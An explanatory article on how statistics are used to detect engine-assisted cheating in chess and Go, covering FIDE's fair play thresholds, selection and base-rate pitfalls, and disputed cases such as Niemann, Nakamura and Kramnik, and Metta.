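### The FIDE rules in 2026

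The current rules are FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024. The FIDE Council updated the related definitions, financial rules and title rules in December 2025, but its 2026 decisions list no change to the regulations themselves.

The Fair Play Commission investigates suspected cheating, and the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission gives the verdict. The investigation is usually done by a panel of up to three members, who consider physical evidence, witnesses' observations and statistics, and may ask grandmasters for an opinion. If the panel unanimously finds no cheating, or too little evidence, it dismisses the complaint. Otherwise it writes a report, and the full Fair Play Commission votes on whether to send the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission. The player can appeal the verdict to a second chamber of that commission and then to the Court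 of Arbitration for Sport. National federations handle most incidents at tournaments that need only standard protection, unless a titled player is involved.

The regulations give z-scores three roles:

- Online, a score above 4.25 creates a presumption of cheating without any other evidence.
- In person, the score must be above 5.00.
- Where other evidence exists, a score of 2.50 or more can support it.

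The score combines the three tests in Regan's method, the only one FIDE currently approves. Once the presumption applies, the player has to prove their innocence. The regulations allow the presumption to rest on a single game, but a normal game could hardly produce a high enough score. In a game with 22 usable moves and an expected match rate of 50%, a player who matched the engine every time would score only 4.7 on the match test.

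FIDE justifies the online figure by saying it gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the player cheated. Those odds imply a base rate of roughly 1 in 95, which is inside Regan's range. FIDE says much the same of the in-person figure. In an earlier text, it presumed cheating at a score of 4.25 unless the player could show fair play on the balance of probabilities. In person, that score gives odds of only 19 to 1, or a 95% probability of cheating.

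A score of 2.50 is weak compared with these, but other evidence can change the odds of cheating before the test is applied. One honest player in 161 would reach this score. If an arbiter's observations already put the chance of cheating at 50%, the score raises the odds to as much as 161 to 1, or 99.4%. If the observations justify only a 10% suspicion, it raises the odds to about 18 to 1, which is below 99%. The other evidence must also be independent of the moves. A grandmaster's opinion that the play looked inhuman is based partly on those moves, so including it would count some of the same evidence twice.

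FIDE's *Ethics and Disciplinary Code* (2024), in the amended text put to that year's General Assembly, allows fines of up to €50,000 and bans that ordinarily last from one month to 15 years. The commission can impose a lifetime ban in exceptional cases of repeated offending. Sanctions normally stay in force during an appeal. In March 2025 the FIDE Council approved a working group on sanctions for breaking the fair play rules.

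Accusers also face limits. The Fair Play Commission treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that a player is performing above their rating. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) applied the comfortable satisfaction standard and held, by a majority, that an unvalidated statistical method was not an adequate basis for publicly linking named players with cheating.

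### Choosing the games afterwards

Suppose a player's nine-game tournament looks ordinary overall, but games 5 to 8 give z = 4. The player may have cheated only in those games, or the investigator may have found a chance result by searching for the most suspicious stretch. Nine games contain 45 possible stretches of consecutive games, counting single games. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the chance of a false alarm by the number of selections the investigator could have made, so the 1 in 31,574 chance for z = 4 becomes about 1 in 700, equivalent to about z = 3. If the investigator could have picked any combination of games, such as 4 to 6 plus 8 and 9, there are 511 possible selections and the chance becomes about 1 in 62. Regan warns that the correction can eliminate significance altogether.

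Committing in advance to analysing the whole tournament avoids this problem but dilutes the evidence when a player cheats in only some games. If the other five games were exactly average, the z-score of 4 from four games would shrink to 2.7 over all nine. Checking a running score after every round creates a related problem and requires tests designed for continuous monitoring.

Selection can happen before an investigator is involved. Regan calls a highly computer-like game a "shiny marble" because players notice it. By the time a complaint reaches an official, players have already passed over many other games without complaining.

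The same mistake can be made with groups of players. Regan imagines three players in a 500-player open with z-scores of 3.54, which one honest player in 5,000 would reach. None of them could be convicted on that score alone. He combines the scores into a z of 6.13, or odds of billions to one, and concludes that somebody almost certainly cheated, even after allowing for the look-elsewhere effect. That would be right if he had named the three players beforehand. If they are the three highest scorers, the relevant figure is how often 500 honest players would include three scores that high, which is about once in 6,500 such tournaments. A year's 100,000 player-events would fill 200 tournaments of that size, so the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 1 in 30.

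### Players with a record

A previous sanction for cheating may justify a lower threshold. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, writes that concerns about base rates and the look-elsewhere effect "recede" for somebody marked by a previous incident. Suppose 1 in 50 previously sanctioned players cheat again in person. By Bayes' rule, a score of 4 then gives odds of about 640 to 1 that the player cheated, instead of 6 to 1. The look-elsewhere effect recedes because officials who watch one named person are no longer picking the most extreme result out of 100,000.

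But the 1 in 50 figure is an assumption, and an offence in casual online games may be weak evidence of cheating in a tournament hall. A flagged player is also tested often. Regan gives the example of someone who plays about 25 events a year, which he likens to giving one athlete 25 drug tests. An honest player with that schedule has about a 1 in 1,260 chance of reaching z = 4 at least once in the year.

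A player can stand out without being more likely to cheat. Regan contrasts a player who wears a heavy overcoat in hot weather with one who wears neon-green sneakers. The overcoat is some evidence of cheating because it could hide a device, whereas the sneakers only make the player easier to remember.

FIDE's thresholds are the same for everyone. The commission considers a player's record of past sanctions when it sets the penalty, but it is unclear from the regulations whether that record could also count as the "other evidence" needed for the 2.50 threshold to apply. For in-person chess, it seems wise not to count it until somebody has measured how often sanctioned players reoffend, because one mistaken verdict would then make a second more likely.

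### The price of strict thresholds

One reason for a strict standard is that an innocent player who is found guilty may lose years of a career and cannot easily prove that no engine was involved. Another is that extreme probabilities are uncertain. If honest scores vary just 10% more than the model assumes, a reported z of 5 is really about 4.5. The false alarm rate then rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 360,000, and the in-person odds fall from 700 to 1 to about 73 to 1. An outdated rating could cause a similar error.

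However, a z-score threshold of 5 misses even heavy cheating in a single tournament. If an engine raises a player's match rate from 50% to 60% over 200 usable moves, a gain worth over 600 rating points, the expected z-score is only 2.8 and the chance of reaching 5 is a little over 1%. A player who takes help on a few critical moves is even less likely to be caught. Regan reports that he often gets results between 3 and 4. In that range, the odds for in-person play go from probably honest to probably guilty, but they don't meet the standard of comfortable satisfaction.

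Lowering the threshold slightly would not change much. In 2013 Regan thought that a score of 4.75 or 4.5 might be enough to stand alone, and the simple calculation for in-person play puts 4.75 almost exactly at his preferred 99.5%. At 4.75, the player above would still escape more than 97% of the time. A threshold of 2.50 would catch about 63% of players with that much help, or about 13 of the year's 20 cheats if they all had that much. It would also flag about 620 honest performances.

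As the critics say, most careful cheats go unpunished, and no threshold fixes this for in-person chess when the only evidence is the moves from one tournament. More games would help, as would evidence other than the moves. Regan recommends using high screening scores to decide where arbiters should direct their attention, including to spectators. This harms an honest player far less than an accusation does.

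## What statistics contributed in disputed chess cases

FIDE's Fair Play Commission watched Igors Rausis, a Latvian-Czech grandmaster, for a long time before anyone caught him. His rating had risen from around 2500 to 2686 during his fifties, when most players decline. Yuri Garrett, then the commission's secretary, wrote that Regan's statistics had kept its attention on him. However, the commission did not charge him on the statistics. At a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019, officials found a phone in a toilet he had used, and he signed a statement admitting that he had used the phone during a game. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

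A player who gets steady help also gains rating points, which makes the help harder to detect. Rausis's rating rose from 2500 to 2686, though it is unclear how much of that rise was honest. On Regan's scale, the rise corresponds to about three extra engine matches per hundred moves. A test that compares players with their official ratings will find that excess only until the rating has risen to reflect it.

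Statistics played no part in uncovering the best-known team cheating case. FIDE's ethics commission ruled in 2012 that the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller had cheated with two helpers at the 2010 Olympiad, the main international team event. Cyril Marzolo followed the games from France with an engine and sent moves by text message, disguised as phone numbers. The team captain, Arnaud Hauchard, relayed the moves to Feller by standing behind particular tables in the playing hall. A vice-president of the French federation discovered the scheme when she saw a message about it on Marzolo's phone. Feller denied the charge and blamed the politics of that year's FIDE presidential election. FIDE banned him for two years and nine months, and in 2019 a French court gave all three men suspended prison sentences.

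Feller was rated about 2650 and performed at about 2708, which won him a gold medal for his board. If his moves improved as much as his results did, he matched the engine's choice about one extra time per hundred moves, which no test on nine games could detect. The help may have been much stronger in particular games, but an investigator would have had to know which games those were before counting the matches.

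In 2024, officials expelled grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko from the Spanish team championship after finding a phone in a toilet. FIDE's appeal chamber later revoked his title, in a decision that Chessdom reprinted. A phone or text message can reveal how help reached a player, but a count of the moves that match an engine's cannot.

### Hans Niemann

On 4 September 2022 the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, aged 19, beat Magnus Carlsen with Black at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from the tournament the next day. In an interview that week, Niemann admitted cheating in online games at ages 12 and 16, but said he had never cheated in person. Carlsen stated on 26 September that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. He cited Niemann's unusual progress and his own impression that Niemann had not been tense or fully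 concentrating in critical positions, but offered no statistics.

In October, Chess.com, which was then buying Carlsen's company Play Magnus, published a 72-page report on Niemann. It concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money, the latest in August 2020, when he was 17.

The report also described the site's methods. Chess.com's staff remove opening moves and some endgames, then compare the remaining moves, especially the critical ones, with an engine's. They compare the player with similar players and with the player's own past results, check whether thinking time varies with the difficulty of the move, and ask strong players for an opinion.

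Chess.com can also detect when a player switches to another window during a game, and it reported that Niemann's suspicious moves tended to coincide with such switches. This evidence is valuable because it compares a player with himself. If someone plays much better just after leaving the game window than at other times, an outdated rating cannot explain the difference. But Chess.com did not publish the move-by-move data that outsiders would need to check the comparison.

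For in-person chess, Chess.com called Niemann's rise statistically extraordinary but reported no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other game. Regan had already examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found them normal for his rating. Niemann had gained about 200 rating points in under two years, which is less strange for a teenager whose official rating had lagged during the pandemic. Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated in some of the online sets that Chess.com listed, but did not find support for all of them.

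Fabiano Caruana said he took Regan's clearance with a large grain of salt because he was certain the method had missed a cheat in another case. He did not name the case, so nobody can check it. For any player, though, a normal score over two years is good evidence only against heavy and frequent help. It is weak evidence about a single game, such as the win over Carlsen.

### Games with "100% engine correlation"

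While officials were still investigating, a widely shared video claimed that Niemann had played several in-person games with a "100% engine correlation". The figure came from Let's Check, a feature of the ChessBase software that pools analysis from users running different engines, or different versions of the same engine, for different lengths of time. Let's Check counted a move as a match if any of those engines ranked it first.

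The pooled measure therefore rises with the number of people who have analysed a game, and many people were analysing Niemann's games after the Sinquefield Cup. If an honest grandmaster has a 55% chance of matching one particular engine on each move, the chance of matching it 25 times in a row is about 1 in 3 million. If twenty engines between them favour two or three different moves in most positions, the chance of matching at least one of them might be 85% per move. The chance of 25 matches in a row is then about 1 in 58, so a player with 300 games of that length would be expected to have about five with a match on every move.

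The video's audience compared a figure of the second kind with an intuition of the first kind. A fair comparison would have put other grandmasters' games through the same pool of engines, with as many users analysing each game. ChessBase's manual warned that a high correlation was not a sign of cheating, since strong players can reach one in simple games. According to the manual, only low values were informative, because they could clear a player.

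### Lawsuit, settlement and FIDE's findings

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Play Magnus and others in October 2022 for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful conspiracy to exclude him from chess. In June 2023 a federal judge in Missouri dismissed his competition claims outright and declined jurisdiction over the rest, so no court examined the statistics. The parties settled that August. Chess.com allowed Niemann back on the site and stood by its report, including the statement that it had no determinative evidence of cheating in person. Carlsen acknowledged that statement and said he was willing to play Niemann again.

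FIDE's ethics commission decided its own case in December 2023. Its investigators relied on Regan's analysis of 13 in-person tournaments over three years, including the Sinquefield Cup, and found no statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated in them. They thought he had probably cheated in 32 to 55 online games, well below Chess.com's figure. The commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation.

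Both investigations concluded that Niemann had cheated online, but they differed on how often. A high z-score for a set of 20 games is evidence that the player had help in at least one of them, but it does not show whether he had help in five or all 20. The number of suspect games therefore depends on how investigators decide which games to count, and is less reliable than the finding that the player cheated.

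The chair of a FIDE disciplinary panel, dissenting in a later case, cited the Carlsen decision as authority for the view that there can be reasonable grounds for suspicion even when a full inquiry finds no cheating.

### A streak of 46 games

In the later case, Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, drew attention in November 2023 to a run of online games in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, won 45 and drew one. Each player had three minutes per game. Kramnik wrote that he believed "everyone would find this interesting". According to *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*, a Chess.com news report, he called for an investigation but did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating.

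Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, reproduce a table from an interview with Kramnik that puts Nakamura's performance during the streak at 3627, against a site rating of 3300. A performance rating is roughly the rating at which a player's result would have been exactly as expected. It is a poor measure of a streak chosen for being nearly perfect, because the Elo formula gives an infinite performance rating for any run of only wins, whoever plays it. For 45½ points out of 46 against opponents averaging 2933, the formula gives about 3717. Maharaj and his co-authors could not tell how Kramnik had obtained 3627.

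They accuse Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an honest player would produce the evidence with the chance that the player is honest. To estimate the first of these, they take Nakamura's expected score of 0.8916 against such opponents as his chance of winning each game. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

or about 1 in 35. For the base rate, they borrow the former champion Viswanathan Anand's estimate that 1 player in 10,000 cheats online. They assume that a cheat would be certain to produce the streak. The odds that Nakamura was honest come to 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.6%. With a base rate of 1 in 500, the probability falls to 93.5%.

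The conclusion is more reasonable than the calculation behind it. An expected score includes half a point for every draw, so it overstates the chance of winning, and the formula also treats the one game Nakamura did not win as a possible loss. Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, corrected for both and got a chance of 1 in 521. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the 99.6% to 95%. The base rate is one former champion's guess, and Regan's estimates for online chess are at least 50 times higher.

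The larger problem is that somebody chose those 46 games because they looked extraordinary. Nakamura himself objected that Kramnik had cherry-picked them from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this objection because, under the likelihood principle, only the probability of the observed data matters, not the reason an investigator stopped collecting data. But the observed data include all the other games Nakamura played, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often an honest record of that length contains a streak this unlikely. If honest records nearly always contain one, finding it barely changes the odds that he cheated in either direction.

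### How often such streaks occur

Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, analysed Nakamura's complete record on Chess.com. The site's chief executive had asked for the study and supplied the data, and Rosenthal took no payment. Between January 2014 and July 2024, Nakamura played 57,421 games and scored 83.4%.

Rosenthal first needed the chance of each result in each game. He fitted an Elo-type curve to 293,047 games by seven top players. If A is White's rating and B is Black's, then

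White's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B + 18)/381))

The 18 is the advantage, in rating points, of moving first. A second curve gives the chance of a draw, which is about 12% between equal players and falls as their rating gap grows. The chance of a win is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw.

Rosenthal also checked whether good results come in clusters, which would make long streaks more common than the model predicts. After adjusting for ratings, he found almost no correlation between Nakamura's results in consecutive games, so he multiplied the probabilities of those games together.

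Rosenthal defined a streak as a run with no losses and at most one draw. Many of Nakamura's longest streaks were unremarkable because his opponents were so weak. In one run of 121 games, he outrated them by an average of 1,437 points, and the chance of that result was about 1 in 8. Rosenthal found 21 streaks of at least 25 games with a chance below 1 in 200, and the contested streak ranked eleventh.

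He then simulated all 57,421 games 10,000 times, using the real ratings and colours, and ranked the least likely streaks in each simulated record. The table's last column gives the share of simulated records whose streak at the same rank was at least as unlikely as Nakamura's.

| Rank | Streak | Score | Expected score | Chance beforehand | Simulated records at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
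| 1 | 41 games, March 2020 | 40½ | 33.6 | 1 in 6,943 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 57 games, November 2018 | 56½ | 49.6 | 1 in 5,248 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 61 games, May 2020 | 61 | 55.3 | 1 in 3,058 | 18.3% |
| 4 | 26 games, January 2023 | 25½ | 19.9 | 1 in 2,437 | 12.3% |
| 11 | 46 games, November 2023 | 45½ | 40.4 | 1 in 521 | 25.9% |

More than a quarter of the simulated records therefore had at least eleven streaks as unlikely as the one Kramnik singled out. A rough calculation shows that a record this long is likely to contain at least one. The record has 1,248 separate blocks of 46 games. If each block had a 1 in 521 chance of producing such a streak, the chance of at least one would be 91%, before counting streaks that overlap two blocks.

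Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed games at different speeds and had fitted his curves partly to Nakamura's own games, which might not have been played honestly. Rosenthal repeated the work with only the 35,449 three-minute games. The estimated chance of the contested streak rose to 1 in 231, and the streak became Nakamura's sixth least likely. In 94.5% of the new simulations, the sixth least likely streak was at least as unlikely as this one, so by this measure Nakamura had fewer surprising streaks than luck alone would usually produce. When Rosenthal also left Nakamura's games out of the curve fitting, the chance rose again, to 1 in 192.

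Kramnik also asked why Carlsen had so few such streaks. Carlsen had only one streak with a probability below 1 in 200, but he had played 5,104 games on the site, less than a tenth of Nakamura's total. His average rating advantage was 242 points, compared with 400 for Nakamura.

Rosenthal cautions that his calculation takes Nakamura's rating as given, so a player who cheated consistently in every game would earn a very high rating and their streaks would look normal. The same difficulty arises with Rausis. Someone who cheated in every second game might have no long streaks, while an honest player who suddenly improved would have too many. The study removes the streak as evidence against Nakamura, but it could not have cleared him if there had been other evidence.

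FIDE's Fair Play Commission later had several experts review the same question. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 top blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan and the ratings analyst Jeff Sonas judged Rosenthal's method sound. Regan also tested Nakamura's moves in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament for titled players, and found no evidence of cheating. This test is more informative than any study of streaks, because a player can win every game against weak opponents without playing like an engine.

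Turk and Polson used the episode to check their proposed test, which is based on the order of a player's good moves. They simulated 400 runs of 46 games by an honest player with Nakamura's strength and style, and the test flagged none of the runs. The false alarm rate for such a player is therefore below 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Because the simulation assumed an honest player, its result is not evidence about whether Nakamura played honestly.

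### Naroditsky, Navara and the ruling against Kramnik

Kramnik later published statistics about many other players. In May 2024 he posted a list of twelve under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". He has said the phrase was a joke about the tournament and did not refer to individuals.

The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky became Kramnik's most frequent subject. That October, Kramnik publicly asked Chess.com whether Naroditsky "was allowed to use the chess engine". Kramnik says he asked because Naroditsky had acknowledged running an engine while streaming, and he wanted to know how an engine on a second monitor could follow the moves on the first. Naroditsky maintained his innocence. Regan's analysis of Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games found no evidence of cheating.

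The Czech grandmaster David Navara published an open letter in May 2025 about how Kramnik's posts had affected him. He described panic attacks and trouble sleeping, and his rapid rating had dropped by 68 points. Kramnik denies accusing Navara of cheating and says that Navara misunderstood a post and that he promptly clarified it. Kramnik has sued Navara, Chess.com and Chessdom, a news site that covered the dispute, for defamation.

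Navara's account also bears on how to interpret a drop in a player's strength after a public accusation. Investigators might take the drop as a sign that the player has stopped getting help, but distress can cause the same drop in an honest player, so the drop is poor evidence of earlier cheating.

Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Friends told FIDE that the accusations had made him deeply anxious about his reputation. Kramnik denies that his statements caused the death, and the Fair Play Commission's report mentions the death without suggesting that they did. FIDE's Management Board filed a complaint against Kramnik in November, with testimony from Navara and people close to Naroditsky. The Fair Play Commission added its own complaint in December.

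On 3 July 2026, a three-member chamber of the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges. The members were unanimous on cyberbullying and on his failure to act as a role model, and divided on the other six. They banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

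The majority of the chamber upheld the accusation charges against Kramnik because nobody had validated his method. The chamber did not rule that the method was wrong, and it accepted that experts working from fragments could not prove it unreliable. Kramnik had not fully disclosed the method, and he had declined to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their jurisdiction. He also said that they had misdescribed his work, which concerned "overperforming streaks" and not winning streaks. FIDE stressed in its summary that the case was about how Kramnik had communicated his suspicions. The chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on the accusation charges, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation and that other leading players had voiced similar concerns.

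The majority puts the burden on the accuser, which is sensible because nobody can refute a method without knowing what it is. Chess.com's secrecy raises a similar problem. The chamber added that the people responsible for the other detection systems do not publish data on named individuals, although Chess.com did so in its 2022 report on Niemann.

It also observed that a search for overperforming streaks inevitably targets people who play long sessions while streaming. This is both unfair and statistically flawed, because the players with the most games will have the most extreme streaks even if everyone is honest.

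World Chess reported that Kramnik rejected the ruling and said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

### Who enters the record

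These cases cannot show how many cheats the statistics miss. Rausis, Feller and Shevchenko are on record because somebody found a phone or read a message. A player with a better hiding place or a more discreet helper would not be on record. Niemann and Nakamura came under scrutiny after striking results, which are common among strong honest players.

Even cases with physical evidence may make the tests look better than they are, because officials use statistics to decide whom to watch. Suppose half of all cheats have z-scores above 3. Arbiters watch high scorers closely and catch 20% of the cheats among them, but only 5% of the other cheats. Then 80% of the cheats they catch will have scores above 3. A researcher who tested the method on proven cases would conclude that a threshold of 3 detects 80% of cheats, when it detects only 50%.

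Confessions have a similar weakness. Online cheats often confess after a site has confronted them with its statistics, so a confession is not an independent check on those statistics. Chess.com has also let titled players who confess return under a new account, which gives an innocent player who wants to keep competing some reason to confess. Confessions prompted by something unrelated to the statistics, such as the accidental discovery of a phone, are the most useful for testing a method.

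Players whom officials clear are not a clean sample for evaluating statistical tests either. FIDE found no statistical evidence that Niemann cheated in his in-person games, but it relied on Regan's test to reach that finding, so counting it as a success for the test would be circular.

Random searches would give researchers better data. If arbiters chose players to scan at random, rather than by their scores or results, the cheats they caught would be a representative sample of those carrying a device the scanner can detect. But if cheating at in-person chess is as rare as Regan estimates, arbiters would have to scan about 5,000 players to expect to find one cheat.

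## How Go officials and researchers have judged suspected AI use

Go officials had no equivalent of Regan's model when they first had to rule on suspected engine help. Matches between a player's moves and an engine's are also harder to interpret in Go than in chess. Many positions offer several moves of almost equal value, so an engine's first choice often depends on how long it searches. Many engines also play slack moves once they calculate that a win is almost certain, so their choices are then a poor standard for good play. Honest players also match engines in the opening because they have memorized the engines' openings.

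### The Metta case

In November 2017 Carlo Metta of Italy beat Reem Ben David of Israel in the top division of the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league for national teams. Both were ranked amateur 4-dan, a strong club level about two ranks below Europe's leading amateurs. The Israeli team protested, and in early 2018 the referee found that Metta had used the engine Leela. Pandanet announced in its *Decision* that he would forfeit all his games that season and miss the next one.

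In *Decision* (2018), a thread of 720 posts on the Go forum Life in 19x19, players argued over the ruling. The thread quotes a statement by the league manager, Jonas Egeberg, describing his method. He first checked several of Metta's recent over-the-board games, after the opponents confirmed that the records were genuine. He looked at moves 50 to 150, which include 50 by each player. A move counted as a match if it was among Leela's top three choices and its win rate was within five percentage points of the first choice. Metta matched on 70 to 80% of moves over the board and on 49 of 50 (98%) against Ben David. The other move was Leela's fourth choice, which was less than one percentage point worse than its first.

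Italy appealed, and the league's appeals commission reversed the decision on 18 May 2018. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the commission called Metta's results exceptional enough to explain the suspicion and accepted that the manager had acted in good faith. But it agreed with Italy that the analysis was weak, and found no proof beyond reasonable doubt that the rules had been broken. It thought that convicting anyone of getting help in an internet game was "hard if not impossible" with the tools then available.

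The commission used the criminal standard of proof, which is higher than the "comfortable satisfaction" standard that FIDE requires. A count of matching moves in one game could hardly have met the criminal standard. The ruling cleared Metta of the charge without deciding whether his play had an innocent explanation.

### How unusual was a 98% match?

The answer depends on how often an honest player of Metta's strength matches Leela, which nobody had measured. If an honest player matches on 80% of moves, and each move is independent, they will match on at least 49 of 50 moves in about one game in 5,200. jlt, a contributor to the thread, tried 89%, the highest figure in a small early sample. At that rate, it happens in about one game in 47, so the 60 games of the first three rounds would probably include a false positive.

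Uberdude, a British 4-dan, then ran the same engine on more games. The table gives the results for Metta's first three wins against players of 4 dan or above whose games Uberdude analysed, and for nine games between other players.

| Player | Opponent | Leela's top three | Leela's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metta (disputed game) | Ben David, 4 dan | 98% | 72% |
| Ben David | Metta | 80% | 54% |
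| Metta | Andrey Kulkov, 6 dan | 86% | 62% |
| Kulkov | Metta | 80% | 68% |
| Metta | Dragos Bajenaru, 6 dan | 78% | 60% |
| Bajenaru | Metta | 74% | 50% |
| 18 results from other games | | 54–88% | 34–64% |

Against Kulkov, Metta matched one of Leela's top three choices on 43 of 50 moves, and Kulkov did so on 40. But Kulkov matched Leela's first choice more often, on 34 moves to Metta's 31. Which player looks more like an engine therefore depends on the investigator's arbitrary choice of how many top moves to count. In the disputed game, Metta matched the first choice 36 times, only two more than Kulkov did in a game he lost.

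The 21 results by players other than Metta average 72% for the top three, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. If moves were independent and every player had the same chance of a match, the standard deviation would be only 6.4 points. The 98% game would then be 4.1 standard deviations above average, which should happen about once in 55,000 performances. With the spread Uberdude found, it is 2.8 standard deviations above average, which should happen about once in 390. The league's season had 180 games, or 360 performances, so about one honest player might score that high by chance. This estimate is rough because the comparison games were few and not a random sample.

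The number of performances matters because the disputed game was not chosen at random. Ales Cieply, a member of the appeals commission, recalled in another forum thread, *Questions about a game*, that an Israeli teammate had run Leela on the game and found that Metta's moves almost always matched its choices. The protest therefore began with the same measurement that the league later used as evidence. Metta's games against Kulkov and Bajenaru are a fairer sample of his online play, since nobody picked them for their match rates. His match rate in those games averages 82%, slightly above his over-the-board range.

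Uberdude found it odd that Metta would beat two 6-dans unaided and then use an engine against a 4-dan. But this is a weak defence, because a player might want help in any game that is going badly.

### Why honest players match so often

In Go, one decision often settles the next several moves. Once a player starts a capturing sequence, both sides may have only one sensible reply at each turn. Bill Spight, a frequent contributor to the thread, went through the 50 disputed moves, set aside the obvious replies, and grouped moves that followed from a single idea. That left about 12 real decisions, so he treated the result as 11 matches out of 12 rather than 49 out of 50.

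An honest player with an 80% chance of matching the AI on each decision would match at least 11 out of 12 more than a quarter of the time. But the decisions left after removing the obvious moves should be harder than average, so the honest match rate is probably lower. At 60%, the chance falls to about 1 in 50, still far higher than the result of the calculation based on 50 independent moves.

Other evidence in the thread also suggested that honest players can have high match rates. John Fairbairn once invited visitors at a London tournament to predict every move of a professional game they had never seen. He remembered typical scores of 60 to 70%, with some hints about the area of the board. In a recent game, he found that 64 of 100 moves were next to the opponent's last move or one space away from it. Bartleby initially considered a 98% match very strong evidence. He then ran an engine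 on five of his own chess games from 1992 and found that he had matched one of its top three choices 74.5% of the time. He said he would have to rethink his position.

Leela was an awkward reference engine. Uberdude put the version in question, 0.11, at about 5 or 6 dan, close to the level of the players in the dispute. Its developers had trained it on games by strong humans, so its initial candidate moves were often ones a good amateur would consider. A player could therefore match Leela's moves through ordinary good play, whereas a long run of matches with a far stronger engine would at least imply unusual quality. Leela's choices also changed with search time. At move 51, Metta played Leela's first choice, but a longer search ranked a different move first.

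Kirby proposed a better test in the same discussion. Developers could train a separate network to predict the moves of players at each rank, then calculate how likely a 4-dan would be to play the disputed moves. This would be roughly the Go equivalent of Regan's projections for chess. Networks that predict moves by rank now exist. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) uses one, KataGo HumanSL, to estimate the strength of Go players. None of the rulings described here relied on such a model.

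### The case for suspicion

Several strong players still thought Metta had used an engine. One of them, who posts as Lukan, wrote that most top European players were angry about the appeal and noted that the commission had not called Metta innocent.

Milos Bojanic, a 5-dan, made the most systematic attempt to support the charge. He said he ran a quick engine check on all 180 league games and found fewer than ten that looked suspiciously similar to Leela's play. After a closer look he discarded some, including one of Metta's, and two of the few that remained were Metta's. This partly addresses the selection problem, because Bojanic searched the whole league and had started with a different player in mind. Critics replied that he should have applied the full analysis, including his method of picking out important moves, to many other players.

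Cieply also published an analysis after the ruling. jlt summarised it as three points: Metta had done unusually well in the league, he had made more good moves and fewer bad ones than usual, and his side had submitted a questionable game record. jlt noted that the first two are the same point, since anyone who plays better moves will beat stronger opponents.

The record was from a game that the Italian appeal had included among Metta's over-the-board games. He had played it online, and the appeal's copy showed the board rotated 180 degrees. The Italian side said the game was included by mistake, which Cieply doubted. Either way, the episode is a reason for investigators to get comparison games from tournament organisers rather than from either party.

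Move times gave the defence some support. Metta had played many of the disputed moves too quickly to copy the position into Leela and wait for a useful answer. He spent two seconds on move 51, which Spight did not consider obvious, and three seconds on moves 73, 95 and 137. But Uberdude pointed out that a cheat could look up a whole sequence and play it quickly for as long as the opponent followed it, so fast moves do not rule out help.

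Spight thought the match rate might justify cancelling the result of the game, but he wanted evidence from at least ten games before anyone punished the player. The distinction seems sensible, since a cancelled result harms an innocent player far less than a two-season ban does.

### Counting lost points

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, the second of whom is a professional player, avoid several of these problems by measuring how good each move is instead of whether it matches. They define the effect of a move as the change it makes to the expected score margin:

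effect = expected margin after the move − expected margin before it

Both margins are calculated from the point of view of the player making the move. If a player is ahead by an expected 6 points and a move reduces this to 4.5, the move's effect is −1.5. An excellent move has an effect near zero even if the engine ranks another move higher, so a player's choice between equally good moves does not distort the result.

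They tried to judge four online games from the game records alone, without any history of the players. In one game that they considered honest, both players' moves had an average effect of about −0.65 points. In another, where they suspected both players of using an engine, the averages were −0.25 and −0.20. At these rates, each player would give away about 65 points over 100 moves in the first game and 20 to 25 in the second.

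The average effect depends on the type of game, so Egri-Nagy and Törmänen combine it with other signs. In a game with engine help, the win rate often climbs steadily to 99%, whereas the lead tends to change hands between well-matched humans. They also look for several moves that the engine recommends but most humans would find unnatural, and for near-constant move times, such as about five seconds for every move.

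The most distinctive sign of AI use is that many engines start to play slack moves once the win rate reaches about 98%. In one of the four games, White made almost no mistakes against a professional before reaching 98% at move 86. White's moves then lost more points, while the win rate stayed at 99%. In another, Black's average effect was −0.16 until move 61, and the moves became sloppier once the win was nearly certain.

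This pattern is better evidence than near-perfect play or slack play alone, but it isn't conclusive. Humans also play safe when they are ahead, and an engine that takes the score margin into account may not play slack moves. The thresholds also have no measured error rate. The two researchers never learned whether the suspects in their four games had cheated, and say there was no hard evidence in any of them.

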